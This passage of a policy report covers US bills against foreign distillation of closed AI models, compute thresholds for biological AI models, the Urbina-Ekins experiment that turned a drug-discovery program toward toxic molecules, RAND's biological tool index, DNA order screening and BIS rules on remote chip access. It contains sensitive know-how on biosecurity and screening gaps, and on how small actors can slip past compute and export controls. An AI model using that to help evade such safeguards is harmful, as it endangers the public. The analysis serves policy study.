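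If Moonshot did copy Fable, such a group would benefit without ever having an Anthropic account. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) makes a similar point about Chinese laboratories, which can pick up copied abilities from one another's open-weight models. The author's employer, the Law Reform Institute, favours sanctions against the companies responsible, but he acknowledges that controls on named organisations can't easily reach this second round of copying.

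### The White House memo and the two bills

The White House responded on 23 April 2026 with a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security, the memorandum said that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign organisations, mostly based in China. The White House promised to tell American companies what the government knew about the methods and people involved, help them coordinate, and develop good practice with them. It also promised to explore ways of holding foreign actors accountable, but imposed no penalties.

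Members of Congress have proposed penalties in two bills. As introduced on 15 April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations and individuals that had copied closed American models without permission. The department would publish their names. Officials from several agencies would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations, and the president could freeze any property they held in the United States.

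The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252) is similar but stricter. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 5 August. The Commerce Department would investigate, and those it identified would have to be placed on the Entity List and have their property frozen. The president could waive the penalties by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest.

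Before the Senate bill appeared, Just Security argued that sanctions should be optional. The president could then offer to withhold them in return for a promise to stop copying. The waiver in the Senate bill keeps some of that flexibility.

Adding a company to the Entity List may not stop it from buying an American model's answers over the internet. CNAS points out that the Commerce Department doesn't treat online access to a model as an item under its export rules. The model's owner or a separate sanction could still prevent the purchase. Freezing the company's property would go further, because Americans could then no longer do business with it.

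The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that carrying out the bill would require spending $35 million through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The full House doesn't appear to have voted on it since.

S. 5252 went to the Senate Banking Committee. By 1 December, lawmakers were circulating some of its provisions as possible additions to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A few days later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips and chip-making equipment. It didn't list S. 5252 among them, and Congress hadn't yet published the defence bill's final text.

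### Whether these measures would catch a small group

Neither bill sets a minimum group size, so even three people could commit what both bills call a "model extraction attack", which includes training a model on a closed model's answers when the owner's terms forbid it. Location and ownership matter more than size, as four hypothetical groups show.

| Group | What it does | Do the bills cover it? |
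|---|---|---|
| Three people in Ohio | Train on answers from a closed American model, against its terms | No, because the bills apply only to foreign persons |
| Three Germans in Berlin | The same | Yes, although Germany is an ally |
| Three Germans in Berlin | Train on answers from a closed French model | No, because the owner isn't American |
| Three people anywhere | Fine-tune an open-weight model | No, because the bills protect only closed models |

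The U.S. Senate bill counts anyone located in the United States as a United States person, whatever their nationality. It also counts American citizens who live abroad. The bill would therefore not cover the Ohio group even if all three members were Chinese citizens, unless they worked for a foreign company that it did cover.

The Berlin group might be a university team with no harmful purpose. Toner notes that companies largely regard academic distillation as legitimate, and both bills exempt work that follows the model owner's terms or has its permission. But the owner writes those terms, so a company could make a research project count as an attack under the bill by changing a clause in its contract. Meanwhile, a group of criminals in Ohio would commit no offence under it.

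Maldonado (2026, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*) supports the House bill but wants targeted changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. One possible change is a minimum scale below which the bill wouldn't apply, which would protect a university team but also exempt small hostile groups abroad.

Officials would probably pursue the large campaigns first. Both bills let them infer a group's purpose from signs such as how many questions it asks, whether it coordinates many accounts and when a competing model is developed. Those signs fit a company like MiniMax much better than three people with one paid account. A foreign company that sells software to Americans also has a lot to lose from sanctions, but a few hobbyists or criminals may have no American property to freeze, so the penalties might not deter them.

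Existing law doesn't depend on nationality in the same way. CNAS thinks using fraudulent credentials to access an American company's service may be wire fraud or a computer crime, and those laws would also apply to a group in Ohio. If the group opens an account under its real name, pays for it and only breaks the terms of service, the company may only be able to close the account or sue.

A company can take legal action against a small network, as Microsoft did in December 2024 when it sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models. Customers used the service to make fake sexual images of real people. Microsoft named defendants in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. The case concerned stolen accounts rather than distillation, and Microsoft could bring it only because the operators were using its servers.

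Better detection by the companies would help against small groups in any location. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill of 22 October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation attacks. If a company could recognise distillation from the questions alone, it could close the Ohio group's account as easily as the Berlin group's. But both groups could still download Kimi K3 and use it as the teacher.

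## Specialised biology and chemistry models

Fine-tuning and distillation rely on a large general-purpose model that somebody else has trained. Developers working on proteins, DNA or drug molecules may not need one. They can train a small model on biological or chemical data alone, and it may perform its one task better than any language model.

### Why small models can lead in biology

A protein model can be much smaller than a language model because it learns only about proteins, while a language model has to learn something about law, cookery, programming and thousands of other subjects. The protein model reads each protein as a string of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, of which there are about 20. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, most of which have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

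Suppose a university group trains a protein model with 100 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, counting each amino acid as one token. By the formula in the first section, that takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 42 hours on one H100. California's threshold is more than a million times higher.

Good data are often scarcer than chips. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that the Protein Data Bank, a collection of experimentally determined protein structures, had 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year. Protein sequences are easier to get, and public databases held about 7 billion of them. If the average sequence has 200 amino acids, that makes 1.4 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train Llama-3 8B. A developer who has used all the good data gains less from buying more chips. Epoch AI concludes that compute doesn't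 appear to be the main bottleneck in biological AI, and that it may matter even less for abilities related to misuse.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, led its field with very little compute. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts the training compute of Evo 2, a large DNA model, at about 150 times AlphaFold's. The estimate for Evo 2 below implies that AlphaFold took roughly 15 chip-months, or under two months on eight H100s.

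More compute improves some biological models. xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion parameters, did better than Meta's smaller ESM2-15B on most tests. Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, reports that the ESM models' ability to work out protein structure improved predictably with compute. But these are protein language models, which developers train on huge sets of sequences and can adapt to many tasks. Training the leading ones took about ten times as much compute as training the leading single-task tools, such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI. A regulator who ranked biological models by training compute would therefore place some of the best tools well below the leading protein language models.

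### The American threshold for biological models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tried to cover dangerous biology models that use little compute by setting a lower reporting threshold for them. Developers had to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if they used "primarily biological sequence data". The reports covered cybersecurity, tests for dangerous abilities and other precautions.

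The biological threshold was 100 chip-months, a thousand times lower than the general one. It was one of the few compute rules that a small developer training a model from scratch might have had to consider.

The table compares five biological models with both numbers. The figure for xTrimoPGLM-100B is Epoch AI's estimate. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the developers trained the model on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. At one token per base pair, the usual formula gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Asimov Press puts ESM3, a protein model, at about half that. The figure for the largest EDEN model, which has 28 billion parameters, assumes training on all 9.7 trillion tokens mentioned in *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*.

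| Model | Trained on | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-months | Compared with 10^23 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Proteins | 1.5 × 10^22 | 15 | 1/7 | 1/6,700 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 600 | 6 times | 1/170 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 11 times | 1/90 |
| EDEN, largest version | DNA from mixed samples, such as soil | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1,600 | 16 times | 1/60 |
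| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2,200 | 22 times | 1/45 |

All of these except AlphaFold exceed the biological threshold, and none comes near the general one. A developer with 300 H100s could match Evo 2's training compute in a little over seven months. Small biology developers can therefore get much closer to the largest training runs in their field than small language model developers can.

Epoch AI pointed out that the word "primarily" left a gap. Suppose a company trains a language model with 10^25 FLOP on 10 trillion tokens, including every known protein sequence. By the rough count above, proteins make up 14% of the data. The lower threshold doesn't apply because the data aren't primarily biological, and the run is too small to meet the higher one. Yet the model might be as good at biology as a smaller, purely biological model whose developer had to report it.

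The American order also didn't bind Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, which trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, the model that Epoch AI singled out as exceeding the threshold.

The threshold also missed most models in the field. Among models whose developers report enough to estimate training compute, it ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. One H100 can perform 10^17 FLOP in about four minutes. If a government set the threshold low enough to include AlphaFold, many of the extra reports would probably come from harmless academics, because universities produce most of the published models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether compute is a good proxy for risk in these tools.

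President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the laws in the first section's table has a separate threshold for biology, and no other jurisdiction seems to have adopted one.

The EU's 10^23 figure applies to models that generate language, images or video. Evo 2 generates DNA, so it probably doesn't count as a general-purpose model, however much compute its training used. If it doesn't, the Commission couldn't designate it as a systemic risk either, because that power covers only general-purpose models.

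### A drug-discovery program in reverse

Some chemical models need so little computing that no practical threshold could cover them. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins work at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs. While preparing a conference talk on how people might misuse such software, they changed their program to favour molecules it predicted to be toxic, which it normally avoided.

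A drug discovery program running on a 2015 Mac proposed about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many appeared to be new. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in 2022.

If the Mac performed a trillion operations a second throughout, it did about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the American biological threshold. That threshold wouldn't have applied anyway, because it covered biological sequences and not drug molecules.

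The experiment didn't show that anyone could make these substances, or that they would be as toxic as the software predicted. Nobody synthesised or tested any of the molecules, and the researchers decided not to narrow down the list. The six hours also don't include the time that experienced chemists had spent developing the program.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, ideas that seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation based on this experiment could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon. The two views are compatible, since a list of candidates is more useful to people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

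### RAND's index of biological tools

The Urbina experiment concerned one program, but RAND's European branch and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to assess the whole field of biological tools. As Zakaria (2026) describes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, they defined eight categories, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and predicting the properties of pathogens. They found 1,131 tools, chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study, and gave each of these a combined score based on its misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability.

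RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning of high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that someone should review them case by case. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source, so no regulator could recall them.

A Red score is a reason to investigate a tool, but it doesn't prove that anyone could cause a disaster with it. Zakaria recommends urgent, deeper testing of the priority tools. RAND scored only 57 of the 1,131 tools and picked those for being advanced, so the 13 Red scores don't show that almost a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The 13 are about 1% of the full 1,131, but nobody scored the other 1,074.

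The index supports the argument that compute is the wrong measure for these tools. According to Zakaria, developers can build many of them with modest compute and open data, so hardware controls often miss them. The 1,131 tools in the index came from 76 countries. A government regulating frontier language models deals with a few companies, but to regulate these tools it would have to deal with hundreds of university groups, many of them abroad.

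Other researchers have been less worried. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the published research and found it early, often speculative and sometimes weak in its methods. It concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. Evo 2 and most of the models in Epoch AI's newer survey came out after that review, so its conclusion needs rechecking. Its criticism of the evidence still applies in part, because a tool's performance on a computer is weak evidence of what a person could do with it in a laboratory.

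### What a trial with novices found

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 Boston-area adults with little or no laboratory experience and tested them in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so refusals by those filters don't explain the results.

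The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models succeeded (5.2% of that group), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter to 2.6 times the internet group's success rate. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

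The other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell task, 69% of people succeeded with language models and 55% without, and people with models generally got further through the steps of each task. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that people were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with a language model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have noticed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

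The trial is good evidence that in 2025, a chatbot couldn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. But the researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, which a hostile novice would have to find. They also warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists using specialised tools. The participants struggled with practical skills that a trained biologist already has. A biologist might instead lack a design for a protein or a stretch of DNA, which these tools provide. Zakaria mentions researchers who used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria rather than people. They made some of these viruses in the laboratory, and the viruses killed the bacteria as intended. This suggests that experts can turn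 a model's designs into something that works. No trial like Hong's has yet measured how much these tools add to what experts could do without them.

Specialised tools may also become easier for novices to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a language model acting as an agent could choose a biological tool, run it and fix problems for someone who doesn't understand it. The Forum, an industry body for the large AI companies, helped fund Hong's trial. If agents become good at this, rules for the companies that make them could limit what novices do with small biological models, but wouldn't limit experts who can run the tools themselves.

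### Restricting access to tools

If compute doesn't separate dangerous biological models from harmless ones, governments can try other controls. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on nine measures that RAND proposed in August, including protection for biological tools and data, and limits on the materials needed for a weapon. But *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes practical steps against misuse as underdeveloped.

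Suppose a university group builds a protein-design tool without considering how anyone might misuse it, and a few hostile biologists with one good graphics card want to use it.

The university could keep the tool on its own server and check users' identities before giving them access. Urbina and his co-authors proposed something similar for chemistry, with a waiting list, credential checks and a limit on how many molecules each user can generate. The biologists would then have to pass the check or find another tool.

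This works only if the university does it before releasing the model, and few developers do. In Epoch AI's survey, 58% of models came with public code for running them and 23% with public weights. Only 3.8% were available solely through an online interface, where the owner can more easily control access. Just 3.2% had any documented safeguards, and more than half of those were frontier language models. A careless group is unlikely to manage access voluntarily, but a funder or journal could make it a condition of funding or publication.

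Once the biologists have a copy of a model, access controls can't stop them from using it. They could also train their own tool, if a small one is good enough. But many small developers start from somebody else's model. About one in five models in the survey was a fine-tuned version of an earlier one, and 58 of those fine-tuned models started from Meta's ESM-2 family. Restricting access to the next model of that kind could affect many small developers at once, though ESM-2 is already public.

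### Restricting sensitive data

Data controls affect small developers more directly than compute controls do. A developer with one graphics card needs data as much as a developer with 10,000 chips does, and can't replace missing experimental results with more computing.

The developers of Evo 2 and of the open version of ESM3 left certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens out of the training data. But both models have public weights, and Epoch AI warns that people who have the missing data can restore the lost ability by fine-tuning. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment in the previous section gave a more encouraging result, though it concerned a language model and written texts. Filtering protects an open-weight model best if the missing data are also hard to find.

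Much of the data is already public and widely copied. A government could still control access to new experimental results, for example by releasing the most sensitive ones only to approved researchers. Hostile biologists would then have to get approval, steal the data or repeat the experiments.

Such a rule needn't affect most of biology. Only about 2% of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, one of the main databases, come from viruses, and only some of those viruses cause disease. But vaccine researchers need the data on disease-causing viruses, so the approval process would have to be quick enough for them to work during an outbreak.

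### Screening DNA orders

Someone has to turn a biological design into physical material before it can infect anyone. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, attributes the danger to a combination of AI models, biological data and manufacturing. Many laboratories order the DNA they need from specialist companies, which can check the customer and compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms.

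Screening DNA orders doesn't depend on how much compute anyone used. If the hostile biologists order a dangerous sequence, the company can refuse it whether they designed it with Evo 2, with a small tool of their own or without AI. Screening doesn't constrain the careless university, which may never order any DNA, but it can stop someone else from ordering a dangerous sequence designed with the university's tool.

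DNA screening works only if the software detects dangerous sequences. According to Zakaria, Microsoft researchers found that the software DNA companies used could miss AI-generated sequences for harmful proteins. The finding prompted work on better detection methods. Screening also has to cover every supplier, because a customer refused by one company can try another. It doesn't help if the biologists already have the material they need.

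Chemistry had less protection when Urbina and his co-authors published their experiment. Many companies make molecules to order, and Urbina's team wrote that there were "few if any checks" to stop these companies from making new and extremely toxic ones, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). A company can compare an order with a list of known chemical weapons, but a new molecule won't be on the list, so the company would have to predict whether it is toxic, perhaps with the same kind of software that Urbina ran on his Mac.

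## Which developers cloud identity checks and chip rules can see

A cloud company that rents out chips can check who a customer is but normally doesn't know what they are training, whereas a company that makes DNA to order can check the customer and also read the sequence. Governments have still turned to cloud companies and chip sellers for help because both keep records of who gets large amounts of computing power.

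### What a cloud company knows about its customers

In the earlier example, a person rents eight H100s for 3 hours and 40 minutes to fine-tune a model on texts about hacking. The cloud company has the customer's account name, email address and payment record, and the IP addresses they logged in from. Its billing system records the type and number of chips and the hours used, which come to about 29 chip-hours and $53. The company can also measure how busy the chips are, how much power they draw and how much data they send each other. A training run usually keeps every chip busy at a steady rate, whereas a service that answers requests gets busier when its users are awake.

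The company can use these records to work out the most computing the customer could have done. Eight H100s running at full speed for that long perform about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the lower European threshold. So the company knows this rental alone can't have crossed any training-compute threshold, even if it knows nothing else about the model.

The cloud company normally doesn't see the training text, the code or the purpose. Customers use rented chips to process medical records and trade secrets, and few would accept a provider that read them. A hospital that fine-tuned the same model on 100 million tokens of patient notes would leave almost the same billing record as the hacker. If the customer rents the chips out to others, the cloud company may not know who the final user is.

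### The 2023 scheme and the 2024 proposal

Banks must verify who their customers are before moving money for them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. The American government would set a compute threshold and adjust it as AI development changed. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. A government office would run the scheme with the industry's help, and the United States would encourage other countries to adopt matching rules.

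Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than restricting chip sales. A chip seller has little control over a chip after delivery, but a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and cut off access at any time. They also wanted to avoid burdening developers who weren't working at the frontier, so their scheme would leave out the customer with eight chips.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that went further in one respect, because it covered rentals of any size. American cloud companies, and foreign firms reselling their services, would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even one renting a single chip for an hour. They would have collected names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details and internet addresses. American customers would have had to answer some questions too, since a company can't tell who is foreign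 without asking.

The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report very large training runs. A company would have had 15 days to tell the department about a foreign customer whose transaction could result in a large model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. Until the department defined such models, Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, on a cluster in one data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s). A foreign group renting eight chips would have had to identify itself, but the cloud company wouldn't have had to report the group's training run.

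The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final version of the rule. The training reports came from the since-revoked Executive Order 14110, but the identity checks go back to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could probably still revive them. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter on chip policy, calls the lack of oversight of cloud customers a "glaring gap" and notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed identity checks.

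Some Chinese companies do have a narrower duty. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers seeking a licence for certain American chips to screen their own customers, to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. This duty may have applied to few chips. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of the H200, the main chip concerned.

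### What the November 2026 rule covers

American law already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. But such a company could apparently rent the same chips in someone else's data centre outside China. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened.

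The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November, before the public had commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

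Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed. The H100's TPP is about 15,800, which is the 989 trillion operations per second from the first section, counted in trillions, multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* calculates that it would take 758 H100s to exceed the limit, or 334 B200s or 223 B300s, which are newer Nvidia chips.

The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can use at once, whereas a training-compute threshold counts all the operations in a training run. A restricted company could therefore rent 700 H100s for years without exceeding the limit. Renting 800 would exceed it immediately, even if the company never trained a large model.

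Data centres that work together count as one. Suppose a company has 400 H100s in Japan and 400 in South Korea, and rents all of them to the same Chinese laboratory. Each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites share work and data as a single system, the total is 12.7 million, and the company needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a digital link between sites is enough for them to be counted together.

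It is less clear whether several small customers count together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the total as the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre. On that reading, three Chinese firms with 300 H100s each would together exceed the limit. But BIS's introduction refers to access for "an entity", which could mean that each customer counts separately. In that case, no small Chinese developer would reach the limit.

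The rule also applies when somebody uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A firm in Singapore that trains a model for a Chinese client could therefore need a licence even if the client never logs in.

### Who has to check whom

Suppose a Taiwanese company wants to sell servers containing American chips to a data centre in Japan. To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, the seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether any restricted company or person owns or controls them, and be able to give BIS that information. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. The seller also counts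 as knowing if it is aware that a prohibited use is very likely.

The duties continue after delivery. The data centre might serve only Japanese customers at first and start renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory a year later. BIS treats that change as a new transfer of the chips, so the data centre would need a licence, even if another company had imported them. Sellers have to warn buyers about this. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule in this way (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

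Data centres that were already providing restricted companies with this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against those that continue without one. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which legal prohibition the licence would lift. BIS will judge applications case by case, so a data centre can't be sure of getting a licence.

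There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. A Chinese retailer could rent 2,000 H100s for this purpose if the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. The retailer couldn't use the system to write product descriptions, because the exception excludes anything that generates new content. But a cloud company normally can't see what a customer is doing with the chips, so the company may have to rely on the customer's word.

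The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS considers chips sent to these five countries especially likely to be diverted to prohibited users.

The new remote-access control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but it never took effect. So neither measure applies to a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia.

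### How much computing the limit allows

A restricted company just below the limit could use about 750 H100s. They would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at the usual 40% of peak speed, roughly 55,000 times as much as the fine-tuning run on hacking texts. The table shows how long various jobs would take.

| Job | Compute | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP | Under 3 minutes |
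| Reaching the EU's indicator for general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP | 4 days |
| Matching the training of Evo 2, the DNA model | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 months |
| Matching the initial training of DeepSeek's base model for R1-Zero | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 months |
| Reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 13 months |
| Reaching the threshold in California, New York and Illinois | 10^26 FLOP | Almost 11 years |

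The limit would hold back a Chinese company trying to match the largest American training runs. BIS says it wants to stop such companies from renting enough computing power to train and run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work. A small developer with 300 H100s, the upper end of the range used here, would have a TPP of about 4.7 million, or 40% of the limit. Even a Chinese developer of this kind would need no licence for its own use, unless BIS added its chips to those of other restricted customers at the same data centre.

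The limit is still stricter than the one in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House described that as about 1,700 advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule and has now formally withdrawn it.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

BIS used to say that its export rules didn't cover renting out computing power. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

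The new rule instead relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets BIS control transfers of goods within a foreign country as well as exports. BIS argues that when a data centre starts using its chips for a prohibited purpose, this counts as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. In its view, it is still regulating the chips rather than the rental service.

WilmerHale questions whether the act authorises every part of the rule. It points out that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extension. The requirement for chip sellers seems the safest part legally, since selling a chip abroad is plainly an export. The requirement for a foreign data centre that already owns its chips is easier to challenge.

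Since 2023, the regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips to other countries if the chips are "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now says this requirement always covered chips in a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier data centres contestable. Data centre operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions may now have to decide whether to report something they had thought was legal.

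The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt. It would authorise restrictions on remote access to controlled items such as advanced chips, according to the law firm Freshfields. The House of Representatives passed the bill in early 2026, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced it in the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged Senate leaders that February to make it a priority. The bill still wasn't law when BIS issued its rule in November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced and pass both chambers again.

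Congress may settle the matter first through another bill. Lau and colleagues report that the latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. According to Eastland, it is one of the three chip bills due to go into the annual defence bill. The Act's effect on small Chinese developers would depend on whether the final text sets a minimum amount of computing power, as BIS does.

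### Seven developers compared

A developer can escape regulation for two reasons. Sometimes no rule applies, so regulators have nothing to enforce even if they know everything about the developer. In other cases, a rule applies but regulators have trouble finding out that the developer has broken it. Better detection helps only in the second case.

The table uses hypothetical developers and the rules in force in early December 2026, along with the state laws that take effect in January 2027.

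| Developer | Training-compute thresholds | Cloud identity checks | Chip export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory renting 1,000 H100s in Japan | EU's heavier duties apply after about 10 months of training, if it offers the model in Europe | Apply, because the data centre has to find out who owns its customers | Apply, but hard to detect if the data centre or its customer hides the arrangement |
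| The same laboratory renting 300 H100s | EU paperwork applies after 10 days of training, if it offers a general-purpose model in Europe | Apply, because the data centre has to show that it is below the limit | Don't apply, unless other restricted customers bring the total above the limit |
| Western start-up renting 300 H100s in the United States | Same as above | No general duty, though the provider sees the account and the number of chips | Don't apply |
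| American university with 64 H100s of its own | EU paperwork applies after about 7 weeks of training, if it offers a general-purpose model in Europe | Don't apply, because there is no cloud provider | Don't apply |
| Hobbyist in the United States with one gaming card | Don't apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |
| Criminal group renting eight H100s in the United States | Don't apply | No general duty, and the provider can't normally see the purpose | Don't apply |
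| Chinese state programme with its own chips | Don't apply to a secret military model | Don't apply | Apply to American chips, but smuggling is hard to detect; don't apply to Chinese chips |

The new rule most directly targets the laboratory with 1,000 H100s. Moonshot has reportedly had access to advanced chips outside China. Whether the rule would cover such an arrangement depends on the number of chips, their location and the data centre's other customers.

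Enforcement can take a long time even against a large company. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026.

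The start-up and the criminal group would look similar to an American cloud company, except that the start-up rents more chips. American companies must refuse business from people under sanctions, so the provider may check both names against a list, but the check finds nothing if neither name is on it. The provider's records could still help the police identify the criminals after an attack. Identifying them would be harder if the group had its own hardware.

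Chip rules can affect a harmless university more than a hostile group. A Brazilian university that buys eight H100s to study crop diseases now comes under the licence requirement for the five countries, while a group in Ohio that wants to write fraudulent emails can rent the same number without a licence. The chips' destination is a weak guide to whether a small developer is dangerous, though it makes sense for the rule to depend on it, because BIS wrote the rule to keep chips away from China and other embargoed countries.

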